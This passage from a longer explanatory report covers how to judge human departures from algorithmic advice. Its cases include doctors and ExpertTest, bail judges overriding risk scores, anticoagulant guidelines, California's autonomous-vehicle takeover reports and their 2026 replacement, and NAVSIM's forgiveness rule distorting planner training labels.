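α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

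ε measures the worst mismatch. It is zero if the record makes the two possible orders of the human's choices equally likely in every pair. If the record makes the odds 51:49 in the worst pair, then ε = 0.01, and with 100 pairs the middle term is 0.63. The true rate may be far lower than this worst case, but the theorem offers hardly any protection. Evaluators should use only as many pairs as they can match closely, and report how the result changes as they add less closely matched pairs.

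Close matches are hard to find when the record is detailed. In the bleeding study, no two patients were identical once Alur and colleagues used the raw blood tests, blood pressure and pulse instead of the score's bands. Most pairs were still very close, and the p-values remained low. For a full chart or a video, they suggest either using more elaborate tests of the same hypothesis or training two models, one on the record alone and one on the record plus the human's choice, and checking which predicts new cases better.

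The test can also mislead because it assumes that the human's choice doesn't change the outcome. This is partly a problem for the bleeding study, since a patient at home can't have an urgent procedure in hospital. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit. The one she admits has a procedure, which counts as an adverse outcome. The other goes home, where a similar bleed stops by itself, and no adverse outcome is recorded. The test result would then suggest that the doctor knew which patient was in danger.

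Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' procedures greatly reduce this problem. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure, and the records show when discharged patients return to the same hospital system. These safeguards help, but they miss bleeds that stop at home and patients who go to another hospital. In the published figures, about half of the admitted patients had an adverse outcome, compared with around 3% of those sent home. The doctors' judgment probably explains much of that gap, but the study can't separate it from the effect of admission itself.

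The error can also go the other way, because a drug that prevents a stroke makes the doctor's correct choice look like a false alarm. ExpertTest is therefore best suited to diagnoses and forecasts, where the answer is the same whatever the human says. It is a poor test of treatment decisions unless the evaluator can find an outcome that the treatment doesn't affect.

### Finding the cases where human judgment helps

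Knowing that doctors add information on average doesn't tell a hospital which patients the doctors should see. Alur and colleagues returned to the bleeding data in 2024 to look for these patients. They grouped 2,893 patients by identical inputs, which produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. At the usual 5% level, testing each group separately would produce about 33 false positives if doctors added no information. Correcting for this requires a p-value below about 0.00007 in each group, and a test on a handful of patients can't produce one that low.

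Their solution is to use larger groups of patients who differ on paper, but not in ways that help an algorithm. They call a group S *indistinguishable* for a chosen class of algorithms if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is now a small tolerance. In words, no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary noticeably with the outcome inside the group. If the doctors' choices do vary with the outcome there, they are adding something that the algorithms can't. In the bleeding data, using decision trees with at most three levels of splits as the class, seven groups were enough.

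Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) proved in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that, within such a group, a simple formula based on the human's choice has a lower average squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, whenever that quantity is positive. Suppose a group has 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and no algorithm can tell them apart. The best any algorithm can do is give everyone a 50% risk, which has a squared error of 0.25. A doctor flags 50 patients, of whom 35 are ill. Giving flagged patients a 70% risk and the others 30% lowers the error to 0.21. The covariance between illness and the doctor's flag is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, and 4 × 0.10² equals the gain of 0.04.

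They tested the method on the task of detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in chest X-rays. On average, the humans were no better than the algorithms, but their judgment improved the predictions for a group that made up nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. A diagnosis doesn't change whether the lung has already collapsed, so the human's choice can't affect the outcome here.

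This is more useful to an evaluator with unexplained departures than a single p-value for the whole log, because departures deserve more benefit of the doubt in groups where human choices predict outcomes. But the human may be doing well in a group because the chosen algorithms are too simple to use the record properly, so the class of algorithms should include some that are about as capable as the AI in the comparison.

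### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A test on a log that pools many people's decisions can also hide differences between those people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured these differences among 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic US. For each defendant, the judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

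A judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants she released with the rate among the 80% the algorithm rated safest. A judge who only wants a different release rate will keep the algorithm's ranking and so get the same misconduct rate. If her misconduct rate is lower, her disagreements with the algorithm about who is risky are improving her decisions.

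The algorithm would have released some defendants whose outcomes are missing because the judges detained them. To estimate those outcomes, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges nearly at random within each shift. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate, such as 13.8% when it releases just over 80% of defendants.

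They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Overall, 15.9% of the people the judges released later committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

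The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to say reliably which ones belong to the 10%.

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline results. If they extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, the share is at least 87%, close to the 90%. Without the rota, bounds alone would have allowed any share from 0% to 98%. The 90% figure relies on misconduct being the judges' only legitimate concern, as the law in that city requires. Rambachan's test allows judges more varied aims, but yields only a lower limit on the share who make mistakes.

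#### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The two models' decisions led to almost the same misconduct rates. The better judges' own decisions led to less misconduct than their model's, while the worse judges' decisions led to more.

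This suggests that the difference lies in how judges handle information the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rate did not change significantly.

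So people can have unrecorded information and still use it badly. An evaluator who pooled these judges would correctly conclude that overrides do harm on average, but would miss the judges whose overrides are worth keeping.

Some of the information missing from the algorithm's inputs was recorded elsewhere. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. An AI that reads text could use the same report. When Angelova and colleagues added coded details from the reports to their models, the better judges' advantage remained largely unexplained, though these estimates are imprecise.

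### Departures from the atrial fibrillation guideline

An anticoagulant changes the patient's outcome, so neither ExpertTest nor the bail method suits the decision to give one. Abaluck and colleagues used randomised trials to estimate the drug's effect on each patient, then checked whether doctors treated the patients who would benefit most.

The researchers studied about 113,000 patients seen by nearly 5,800 VA doctors between 2002 and 2013. The guideline uses the CHADS₂ score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. To estimate when each doctor learned of the score, the researchers searched the doctor's notes for its first mention. Even after that mention, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so most departures weren't due to ignorance of the guideline.

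The trials showed that the drug prevents about 6 strokes per 100 patients among those who benefit greatly and 3 among those who benefit little. Judged by this effect on strokes, the doctors chose whom to treat about as well as a random draw. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS₂ scores would prevent 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. The larger gain (22% in the 2022 version of the study, 24% in Abaluck and colleagues' original) would require a new guideline based on all the trial evidence on who benefits.

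The researchers looked for signs that the doctors knew something the estimates missed. They added recorded facts that might have made a doctor hesitate to treat, such as dizziness, fractures, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds, but these explained few of the treatment choices. They also checked whether the kinds of patients doctors tended to treat had benefited more in the trials than the estimates predicted, and found no sign of it. Both checks rely on recorded characteristics, so neither can rule out that doctors acted on something they saw in the room but didn't record.

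The assumption about bleeding risk mattered more. The trials were too small to show whether the drug causes more bleeding in some patients than in others, so the study assumed that it adds the same risk for everyone, about 1.8 bleeds per 100 patients. In a 2025 presentation of a reworked version of the study, Abaluck and colleagues compared this with the assumption that the added risk is proportional to a patient's existing risk of bleeding. The choice matters because the patients for whom the drug would prevent the most strokes also tend to have a higher risk of bleeding.

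In an invented example, a drug would cut one patient's risk of stroke by 6 points and another's by 3. Without the drug, their risks of bleeding are 15% and 3%. If the drug adds 1.8 points of bleeding risk for both, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the first patient gains 4.2 points overall and the second gains 1.2. If the added risk is instead proportional to the patient's bleeding risk without the drug, with 1.8 points added at the average risk of 5%, it is 5.4 points for the first patient and 1.1 for the second. Their net gains are then 0.6 and 1.9. A doctor who treats only the second patient therefore looks wrong if the added risk is constant and right if it is proportional.

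The result for the doctors as a group reverses in the same way. In simulations based on their actual prescribing, none of them do better than the CHADS₂ score if bleeding harm is unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90% do if the harm is proportional to bleeding risk. The trial data don't settle which assumption is true, because the estimated link between bleeding risk and added harm across trials is positive but far too imprecise to rely on.

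Abaluck and colleagues now conclude that following the known guidelines strictly may be worse than treating patients at random. Ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them would do better than following the guidelines strictly. The doctors may have produced this better ranking from recorded information alone, by weighing a danger that the guideline leaves out. If the 81-year-old woman's chart showed an earlier bleed, an evaluator who marks her doctor's departure from the guideline as an error assumes that her bleeding risk does not affect how much harm the drug would do.

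## Reading driver takeovers of automated vehicles

When researchers compare an AI with doctors, they usually run the AI afterwards on patients' charts. When an automated car is tested, the AI drives while a trained driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Each takeover is a departure because the driver stops the AI from carrying out its next action. The driver may have seen a cyclist the sensors missed, or may just have been nervous. Either way, nobody knows what the car would have done without the takeover.

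### What California's reports contain

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report takeovers, which its rules called *disengagements*. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control at once. For cars without a driver, it meant switching off the technology to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

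Companies reported once a year, and only for tests on California's public roads. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports exclude private roads, other states, simulation, and driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. They also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

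Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the 6,584 reports for 2023. Each report has nine fields. Five cover the company, its permit, the date, the vehicle's identification number and whether the vehicle can operate without a driver. The other four cover whether a driver was present, who started the disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), the type of road, and a description of the cause. The reports have no field for the time of day, the car's speed, what its sensors had detected, what the driver saw, or the car's planned path.

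The description could make up for some of this, but companies write it from templates. The 6,584 reports contain only 312 different descriptions. In one of them, the driver judged that the car was too close to the edge of the lane, and the root cause is listed as "object, lane detection or other issue". A reader can't tell from this how close the car was, or whether there was a lorry in the next lane. Ward also cites Anderberg and Olsson, who tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios and found that many had too little information to reconstruct the situation.

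### What changed in 2026

California finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules abolish disengagement reports. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must instead report each takeover in which the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Degraded performance counts as a failure even if the system still works. The duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect the day they were finalised.

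The new reports are monthly and in some ways more informative. They give the time, the coordinates to within about 11 metres, and a plain-language account of the cause using set categories, such as a software issue, the weather or the actions of other road users. The required fields don't cover what the driver saw. The DMV can also ask for sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before the event, but these aren't part of the routine report.

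In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, but the rule's text covered only deactivations caused by a failure or needed for safety. Companies had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a takeover, and they seem to have applied different standards. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) had already criticized the reports because different teams reported different things.

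The new definition should remove many takeovers that have nothing to do with safety. But the company now decides whether a takeover was a response to a failure before anyone outside sees the case. If a driver took over because of something the car never detected, and the company finds no malfunction in its logs, the case may not appear. An evaluator looking for unrecorded information needs these cases most. Totals from before and after the change are also not comparable, so a fall in 2026 would not show that the cars had improved.

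### Half, a quarter or four-fifths

Studies of the old reports disagree about how many takeovers the human started. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews two of them. In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues found that humans had started about half of a sample of Waymo's disengagements. In 2020, Boggs and colleagues put the share at 25%. Ward cites a 2022 study by Zhang, Yang and Zhou that puts it at 80%.

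| Study | Reports covered | Share started by the human |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Waymo, 2014 to 2016 | About half |
| Boggs and colleagues | California reports up to November 2018 | 25% |
| Zhang, Yang and Zhou | California reports up to 2020 | 80% |

Part of the difference probably comes from which companies are in the data. The figure of one half describes Waymo alone. In a pooled sample, the companies with the most takeovers dominate, even if they drive little. In the 2025 figures for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, Nuro drove 3% of the combined miles but had 56% of the takeovers, so a pooled percentage would mostly describe Nuro's cars and drivers.

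The human share of disengagements also depends on the period studied, but studies disagree on the direction of the trend. Boggs and colleagues found that disengagements started by the system became more common month by month, which would lower the human share. Ward summarises a study of reports up to 2019 which found that system disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. That would raise the human share. Both findings could be true, but of different companies.

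Before 2018, some companies did not clearly report who had started a disengagement, so researchers had to interpret the descriptions or leave those cases out. Researchers also distinguish a third type, planned disengagements, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault to see how the system responds. Whether a study counts these as human-started, or includes them at all, changes the percentage it attributes to humans.

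None of the three percentages measures how many takeovers were unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues attribute takeovers started by the driver to drivers who were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or took over as a precaution because they didn't trust the car. Boggs and colleagues attribute 89% of disengagements to problems with the system, including 35% to its planning and 21% to its perception. These findings are compatible because a driver can take over out of discomfort when the car has planned badly, so knowing who started a takeover isn't enough to establish what caused it.

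### Hazards, caution and comfort

Some takeovers happen because the driver sees a hazard that the car has missed. The car may have failed to detect an object, or it may have detected a pedestrian but wrongly predicted that she would stay on the kerb. In the 2023 reports, Ward counted 1,926 disengagements in which a wrong prediction led to an unsatisfactory plan, 29% of the total. Since companies reuse stock descriptions, this count may largely reflect the wording of one or two of them. It still suggests that an evaluator should check for more than undetected objects. If the driver noticed the pedestrian glance over her shoulder and the car registered only her position, the glance is unrecorded information even though the pedestrian is in the record.

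In other cases the car would have coped, but the driver was cautious or did not trust it. It is tempting to count these takeovers as human errors, but many of them are justified. A driver has to act before finding out whether the car will respond. If p is the chance of a crash without a takeover, L is the harm of a crash and c is the cost of a needless takeover, the driver should take over when

p · L > c.

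If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, the driver should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.1%. Just above that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 takeovers will turn out to be unnecessary, but the driver will have been right to make them all. The car's plan was also safe in those 999 cases, so neither the driver nor the car made a mistake. A cautious takeover is an error only if the driver could have seen that the risk was below the threshold.

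Distrust is harder to measure than some studies imply. Song and colleagues report that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones. An earlier study took this pattern as a sign of how much drivers trusted the cars, but both counts would also rise in any month when the cars drove more miles.

Finally, some takeovers are planned, as when the test route ends, and others concern comfort, as when the car brakes too early for the driver's taste. A comfort takeover reflects a difference in aims. It may help engineers tune the car's driving style, but it is not evidence about whether the driver or the car assessed the danger better.

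### Asking the driver at once

Vehicle data alone often can't separate these kinds of takeover, since braking looks much the same whether the driver is frightened or annoyed. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier attempts that used recordings of Tesla and Cadillac drivers. One sorted 739 takeovers by what the driver did (normal, braking, accelerating or evasive), but nobody had recorded the drivers' reasons.

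Schwager and colleagues therefore asked the drivers. Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars with a function that controls speed but not steering. After each takeover, they handed control back and recorded a voice note describing the situation, what they had done and why, and what they had wanted the car to do. The researchers turned the notes into labels, filled in missing reasons where the vehicle data made them obvious, and marked the rest "unknown". The final data cover 17 drivers, 165 drives and 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km, or about one every 1.3 km.

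Drivers most often took over because of personal preference. In one example, the car slowed for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator to go through it faster. The other main reasons were situations the function was never designed to handle, such as red lights, and errors in its map or sensor data. Drivers also differed considerably in how they intervened.

These proportions don't apply to test drivers in robotaxis, because the Porsche function leaves much of the driving to the human and its users were commuters who could intervene whenever they liked. The method does apply. The note about the desired behaviour is especially useful, because drivers may move the pedal or wheel in the same way for different reasons, such as "I wanted to go faster" or "I wanted to avoid the van".

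Nvidia built a similar step into its test cars. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020), a student project carried out with the company, describes software that shows a survey on a screen after every disengagement. The user describes the reason and rates comfort separately for forward-backward and side-to-side motion. A co-pilot operates the system so that the driver can keep watching the road, but the co-pilot may have to guess what the driver saw unless the driver says it aloud.

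The co-pilot can also press a green button to record an unpredictable manoeuvre when the driver has not taken over. The California reports lack these cases, where a human disliked what the car did but let it continue. An evaluator can check the log to see how the car handled them. If it recovered safely from most of them, some takeovers in similar situations were probably unnecessary. The comparison isn't exact, because drivers are more likely to take over when the situation looks worse.

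Drivers who explain a takeover immediately have had less time to invent a reason, but they may still want to look careful. As with clinicians, a stated reason is better evidence if it names something others can check, such as a cyclist on the left.

### What video review can add

Recordings can show why a driver took over even when nobody asked. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied remote driving in Las Vegas. A remote driver in an operations centre drove a car using its cameras, and a safety driver in the car could override them. Both were human, but the information gap between them resembles the one between a test driver and an automated car. Unlike the safety driver, the remote driver saw the road through delayed video and could not feel the car's motion.

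Hans and Adamy used video of the drives to sort 183 interventions into categories such as braking too late for a sign, failing to stop as a light turned red, reacting too late to other road users, and drifting out of the lane. The 25 remote drivers covered about 14,300 km, so there was roughly one intervention every 78 km. The rate fell sharply over a driver's first 400 km of remote driving and then levelled off.

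These figures can't show how often safety drivers are right to intervene, because the study included only cases where the safety driver had acted appropriately and the remote driver was at fault. It left out technical failures and other people's mistakes. The fall in interventions probably reflects learning, but safety drivers may also have become more tolerant as they got to know a trainee.

Remote drivers in this set-up announced what they were about to do, so the safety driver knew what the car was supposed to do next. The safety driver took over if the remote driver did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a danger. An automated car could usefully provide the same information by showing the driver its planned path and saving it at the moment of takeover. A reviewer could then see whether the driver had interrupted a dangerous plan or misread a safe one.

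### Replaying the scene without the driver

We can learn little from crash records about what would have happened without a takeover. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. The other 177 may have prevented crashes, so they weren't necessarily needless. In their own analysis of 168 crashes between 2015 and 2019, 24% involved a disengagement, and in 68% of cases the next event after the disengagement was the collision. Some of these drivers may have been right to take over but done so too late.

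*Counterfactual simulation* estimates what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers use the log from the seconds before the takeover to place a simulated car in the same position at the same speed. They then run the car's software as if the driver had not touched the controls, and check whether the car hits anything, comes too close or breaks a traffic rule. The result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

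Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) and is 30 metres from a junction where another car is edging out. The test driver brakes immediately at 6 m/s². The car needs 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres to stop, so it stops with 18 metres to spare. Now suppose the software would have started braking just as hard, but 1.6 seconds later. By then the car would have covered 19.2 metres, leaving 10.8. It would reach the junction after about 3 seconds, still moving at

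√(12² − 2 × 6 × 10.8) ≈ 3.8 metres per second (8.5 mph).

If the other driver crosses the lane within 2.5 seconds, there is no collision, but if she sees the car coming and freezes in the middle of the lane, the car hits her. The recording can't show which she would have done, because she was responding to a car that was stopping well short of her. Replaying her recorded movements could produce a crash she would have avoided, for example if she pulled out slowly only because the test car had stopped. A simulated driver who reacts to the car is more realistic, but then the result depends on how alert and skilled the engineers have made her.

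A second weakness is that the simulated scene comes from the car's own sensor data, so it leaves out anything the sensors missed, even if the driver saw it. If the driver braked for a ball that rolled into the road and the sensors missed it, the simulated car will drive through safely and the takeover will look needless. Before running a simulation, an evaluator should compare the car's list of detected objects with the video and the driver's account, and add anything missing.

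Simulating each case many times under different assumptions is better than reporting a single result. If the car crashes under every reasonable assumption about how other road users behave, the takeover was needed. If it never crashes, the takeover was not needed to prevent a collision, though it may still have been justified given what the driver knew. If the result varies, the case is unresolved, and the evaluator should report the range of results.

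Who runs the simulation also matters. Outsiders usually have neither the software nor the sensor data, and a company has an interest in finding that its car would have handled the situation. California's new rules take account of this by requiring companies to report every takeover that responds to a system failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened without the takeover.

### Why takeovers per mile cannot rank companies

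Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, divided each company's test miles for 2025 by its disengagements.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

It concluded that Nuro's technology was unproven, citing the company's 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. The gap between Nuro and the others is large enough that it may well reflect a real difference. But the same table also implies that Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's, which the data can't support. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

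The takeover rate depends on both how often the car would have failed and how readily its drivers step in. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. Company A's car would fail 5 times, and its cautious drivers take over another 50 times when the car would have coped. Company B's car would fail 10 times, and its more relaxed drivers take over needlessly 10 times. If the drivers catch every failure, A has 55 takeovers and B has 20, so B looks almost three times as good even though its car would fail twice as often.

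A company that moves its testing from quiet suburbs to a city centre, or tries out new software, should expect more takeovers, which could explain some of Nuro's decline. According to the Assembly's briefing, nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the 2025 reports were driverless, so nobody was at the wheel to take over out of caution. The reports also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which only Waymo had for driverless cars. Small numbers of disengagements make the figures noisier still. With five more, Zoox's figure would have dropped from about 60,700 miles per disengagement to 48,500.

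Ranking companies this way also gives them a reason to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over. That would improve the figure and make the tests more dangerous.

The takeover rate is more useful for comparisons over time within one company, if the routes, the software's stage of development and the drivers' instructions stay the same. Even then, an evaluator should look at hazard takeovers separately, because a fall in the total may only mean that drivers have come to trust the car.

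### A procedure for sorting takeovers

The public reports contain too little to sort individual takeovers, so an evaluator needs the company's logs and video.

1. Set aside takeovers that involve no disagreement, such as planned tests, the end of a route, and cases where the car itself asked the driver to take control. Count the car's own requests separately, since they show where it could not continue.

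2. Collect the driver's reason, preferably a voice note from the moment of the takeover, and record what the driver wanted the car to do. Treat "felt unsafe" as a prompt to look further.

3. Have reviewers judge the danger in two rounds, as in the protocol for medical cases, before and after they hear the driver's reason. Give them the video, the car's detected objects and its planned path up to the takeover.

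4. Simulate the cases in which a collision was possible, after adding any hazard the sensors missed. Vary the behaviour of the other road users and keep the whole range of results.

5. Classify each takeover using the table below, and name the evidence that decided it.

| What the evidence shows | Reading | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that the car did not detect | The driver had unrecorded information | Justified departure |
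| A hazard that the car detected, but its planned path was still dangerous | The car used its information badly | Justified departure, but not evidence of unrecorded information |
| A possible hazard, and the car was already responding safely | Caution | Justified if the risk was high enough on what the driver could see; no error by the car |
| No hazard, and the driver could see that the car was in control | Needless takeover | Unjustified departure |
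| No hazard, and the driver wanted a different speed or style | Comfort | Report separately from safety |
| No visible hazard and no usable reason | Unclear | Undecidable |

6. As with the medical cases, also review a random sample without departures, which here means driving without takeovers. Add any crashes and any events a co-pilot flagged. Some of these may show that the driver trusted the car too much.

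7. Report the results for each driver as well as for the whole fleet. If one driver accounts for most of the cautious takeovers, the total says more about that driver than about the car.

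## Using a recorded human drive as the reference in a driving benchmark

In most driving benchmarks, an AI plans a path through a scene that a person has already driven, using the sensor data recorded on that drive. The person's drive serves as a reference, so the benchmark's designers have to decide how to handle scenes where the person broke a rule.

### How often recorded drivers break coded rules

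*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured compliance with traffic rules in a large Waymo dataset from six US cities. Just over half of drivers always kept a three-second gap to the vehicle in front. Drivers kept within the speed limit a little more than 60% of the time, not counting vehicles moving at less than 80% of the limit. Most breaches were small, and hardly anyone exceeded the limit by more than a third. These figures cover every vehicle the sensors tracked, not only the car that made the recording.

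Other rules give much lower figures. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four datasets and found that between 0.04% and 1.76% of tracked road users crossed a solid line. Some of these crossings are errors in the data. In one dataset, a few vehicles appear to travel at almost 100 metres per second (over 200 mph), and others have the wrong heading, so they seem to extend over lines they may never have touched.

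A real breach of a traffic rule can be sensible. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) mention in *nuPlan*, a paper introducing 1,500 hours of recorded driving, that drivers in Boston love to double-park. Suppose a double-parked van blocks the only lane in its direction. A driver who can see that the oncoming lane is clear will cross the line, pass the van and pull back in. A program that checks for driving on the wrong side will record a breach, although an AI that never crossed the line would have to wait until the van moved.

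### NAVSIM's forgiveness rule

NAVSIM is a public benchmark that draws its scenes from such recordings. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe its second version. The AI receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "left", and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path, and a program scores the result on nine checks:

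score = (product of the penalty checks) × (weighted average of the other checks)

The penalty checks cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. In the weighted average, time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

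Before combining the checks, NAVSIM applies a *forgiveness rule* to each check m:

- AI's result on m = 1, if the human scored 0 on m in the same scene
- AI's result on m = the AI's own score, otherwise

Suppose an AI drives around the double-parked van as the human did, failing only the checks on direction and lane keeping. Without forgiveness, the failed direction check makes its score 0. With forgiveness, both failures count as passes and it scores 1.

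Cao and colleagues introduced the rule so that the benchmark would not penalise manoeuvres justified by context, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. They also wanted to avoid penalties caused by errors in the map or labels. But they warned that the rule could hide important failures, because human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

The rule ignores why the human failed. It treats a driver who crossed the line to pass a van the same as one who drifted over it while looking at a phone, or one whose car only appears to cross because the map is wrong. It also ignores the size of the AI's breach. If the human strayed slightly from the middle of the lane, an AI that strays by several metres also passes the lane-keeping check.

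### What the rule did to training labels

Developers also use NAVSIM's checks to train planners. GTRS-Dense, for example, learns to score a fixed list of 16,384 candidate paths and pick the best. Its training labels come from a program that runs the checks on every candidate in every scene. The program also applies the forgiveness rule, so if the human failed a check in a scene, it labels all 16,384 candidates as passing that check.

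In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the program without forgiveness on all 103,288 training scenes and compared the results with the published labels. The human failed at least one check in 12,576 scenes (12.2%). In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), forgiveness erased a distinction between good and bad candidates that training would otherwise have used. These rates don't describe ordinary driving, because NAVSIM's designers selected challenging scenes and screened out many in which the human scored badly on an earlier set of checks.

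Guo and colleagues call the labels for one check in one scene a column. The rule forgave 13,042 of the columns used in training, meaning that it marked every candidate path in them as passing. Of these columns, 9,982 were for lane keeping, 2,156 for traffic lights and 876 for driving direction. A path fails lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of the route for two seconds outside a junction. In the median forgiven lane-keeping column, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed before the rule was applied.

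Many of the human failures were slight. In 59% of the forgiven lane-keeping columns that had contained both passes and failures, the human stayed within 1.75 metres of the centre line, so in a lane 3.5 metres wide the middle of the car would still have been inside the lane. The forgiven candidates usually strayed much further. Their greatest distance from the centre line had a median of 6.09 metres, compared with 1.43 metres for the human. Even when Guo and colleagues measured from the human's path instead of the centre line, 64% of the forgiven candidates failed. Most of them also failed another check, so they were not labelled as good overall. Still, a rule that forgave only paths close to the human's would have left most of these failures in place.

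The columns can also help explain why the human failed. In about half of the forgiven traffic-light columns, every candidate failed. If none of 16,384 paths could comply, the human probably couldn't have either, and the cause is more likely to be an error in the record or the car's position at the start of the scene. For lane keeping, every candidate failed in only 151 of 9,982 columns. In the rest, at least one candidate kept to the lane, although it may have done so by stopping behind an obstacle or hitting it.

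#### What the planner learned

Guo and colleagues tested how well the released planner's lane-keeping scores separated candidates that kept to the lane from candidates that didn't. They measured the probability that a passing candidate gets a higher score than a failing one (0.5 is chance). The median was 0.71 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, and 0.98 on other test scenes with a similar number of failing candidates.

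Forgiven scenes might simply be harder to judge. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues looked at how well the planner predicted which candidates would leave the drivable area, since forgiveness never changed those labels. A gap of 0.24 in lane keeping remained after this adjustment.

They then trained the planner for another 300 steps, with three runs for each of three sets of labels. One set kept the published labels, one left out the forgiven columns, and one restored the original passes and failures. The table shows score changes relative to training on the published labels, in points out of 100, with forgiveness switched off in the scoring.

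| Labels used in further training | Telling candidates apart on scenes with forgiven lane keeping | Lane keeping where the human failed a check | Consistency between successive plans, same scenes | Overall score, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.71–0.72 | – | – | – |
| Forgiven columns left out | 0.72–0.73 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Original labels restored | 0.82–0.84 | +2.5 to +3.5 | −6.3 to −7.6 | No clear change |

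Restoring the labels brought back part of the lost ability and made the planner keep to its lane more often. It also made successive plans less consistent, which counts against comfort. The overall score did not clearly change. The results were similar after 530 steps. All the runs started from a planner already trained on forgiven labels, so training from scratch might produce larger differences.

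It is also unclear whether better lane keeping in these scenes means better driving. The retrained planner learned something useful if the human had drifted out of the lane by mistake, but it may have learned to get stuck behind a van if the human had crossed the line to pass one. Guo and colleagues did not sort the human failures by cause, and a score without forgiveness counts them all as failures.

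### When the reference fails because of a software fault

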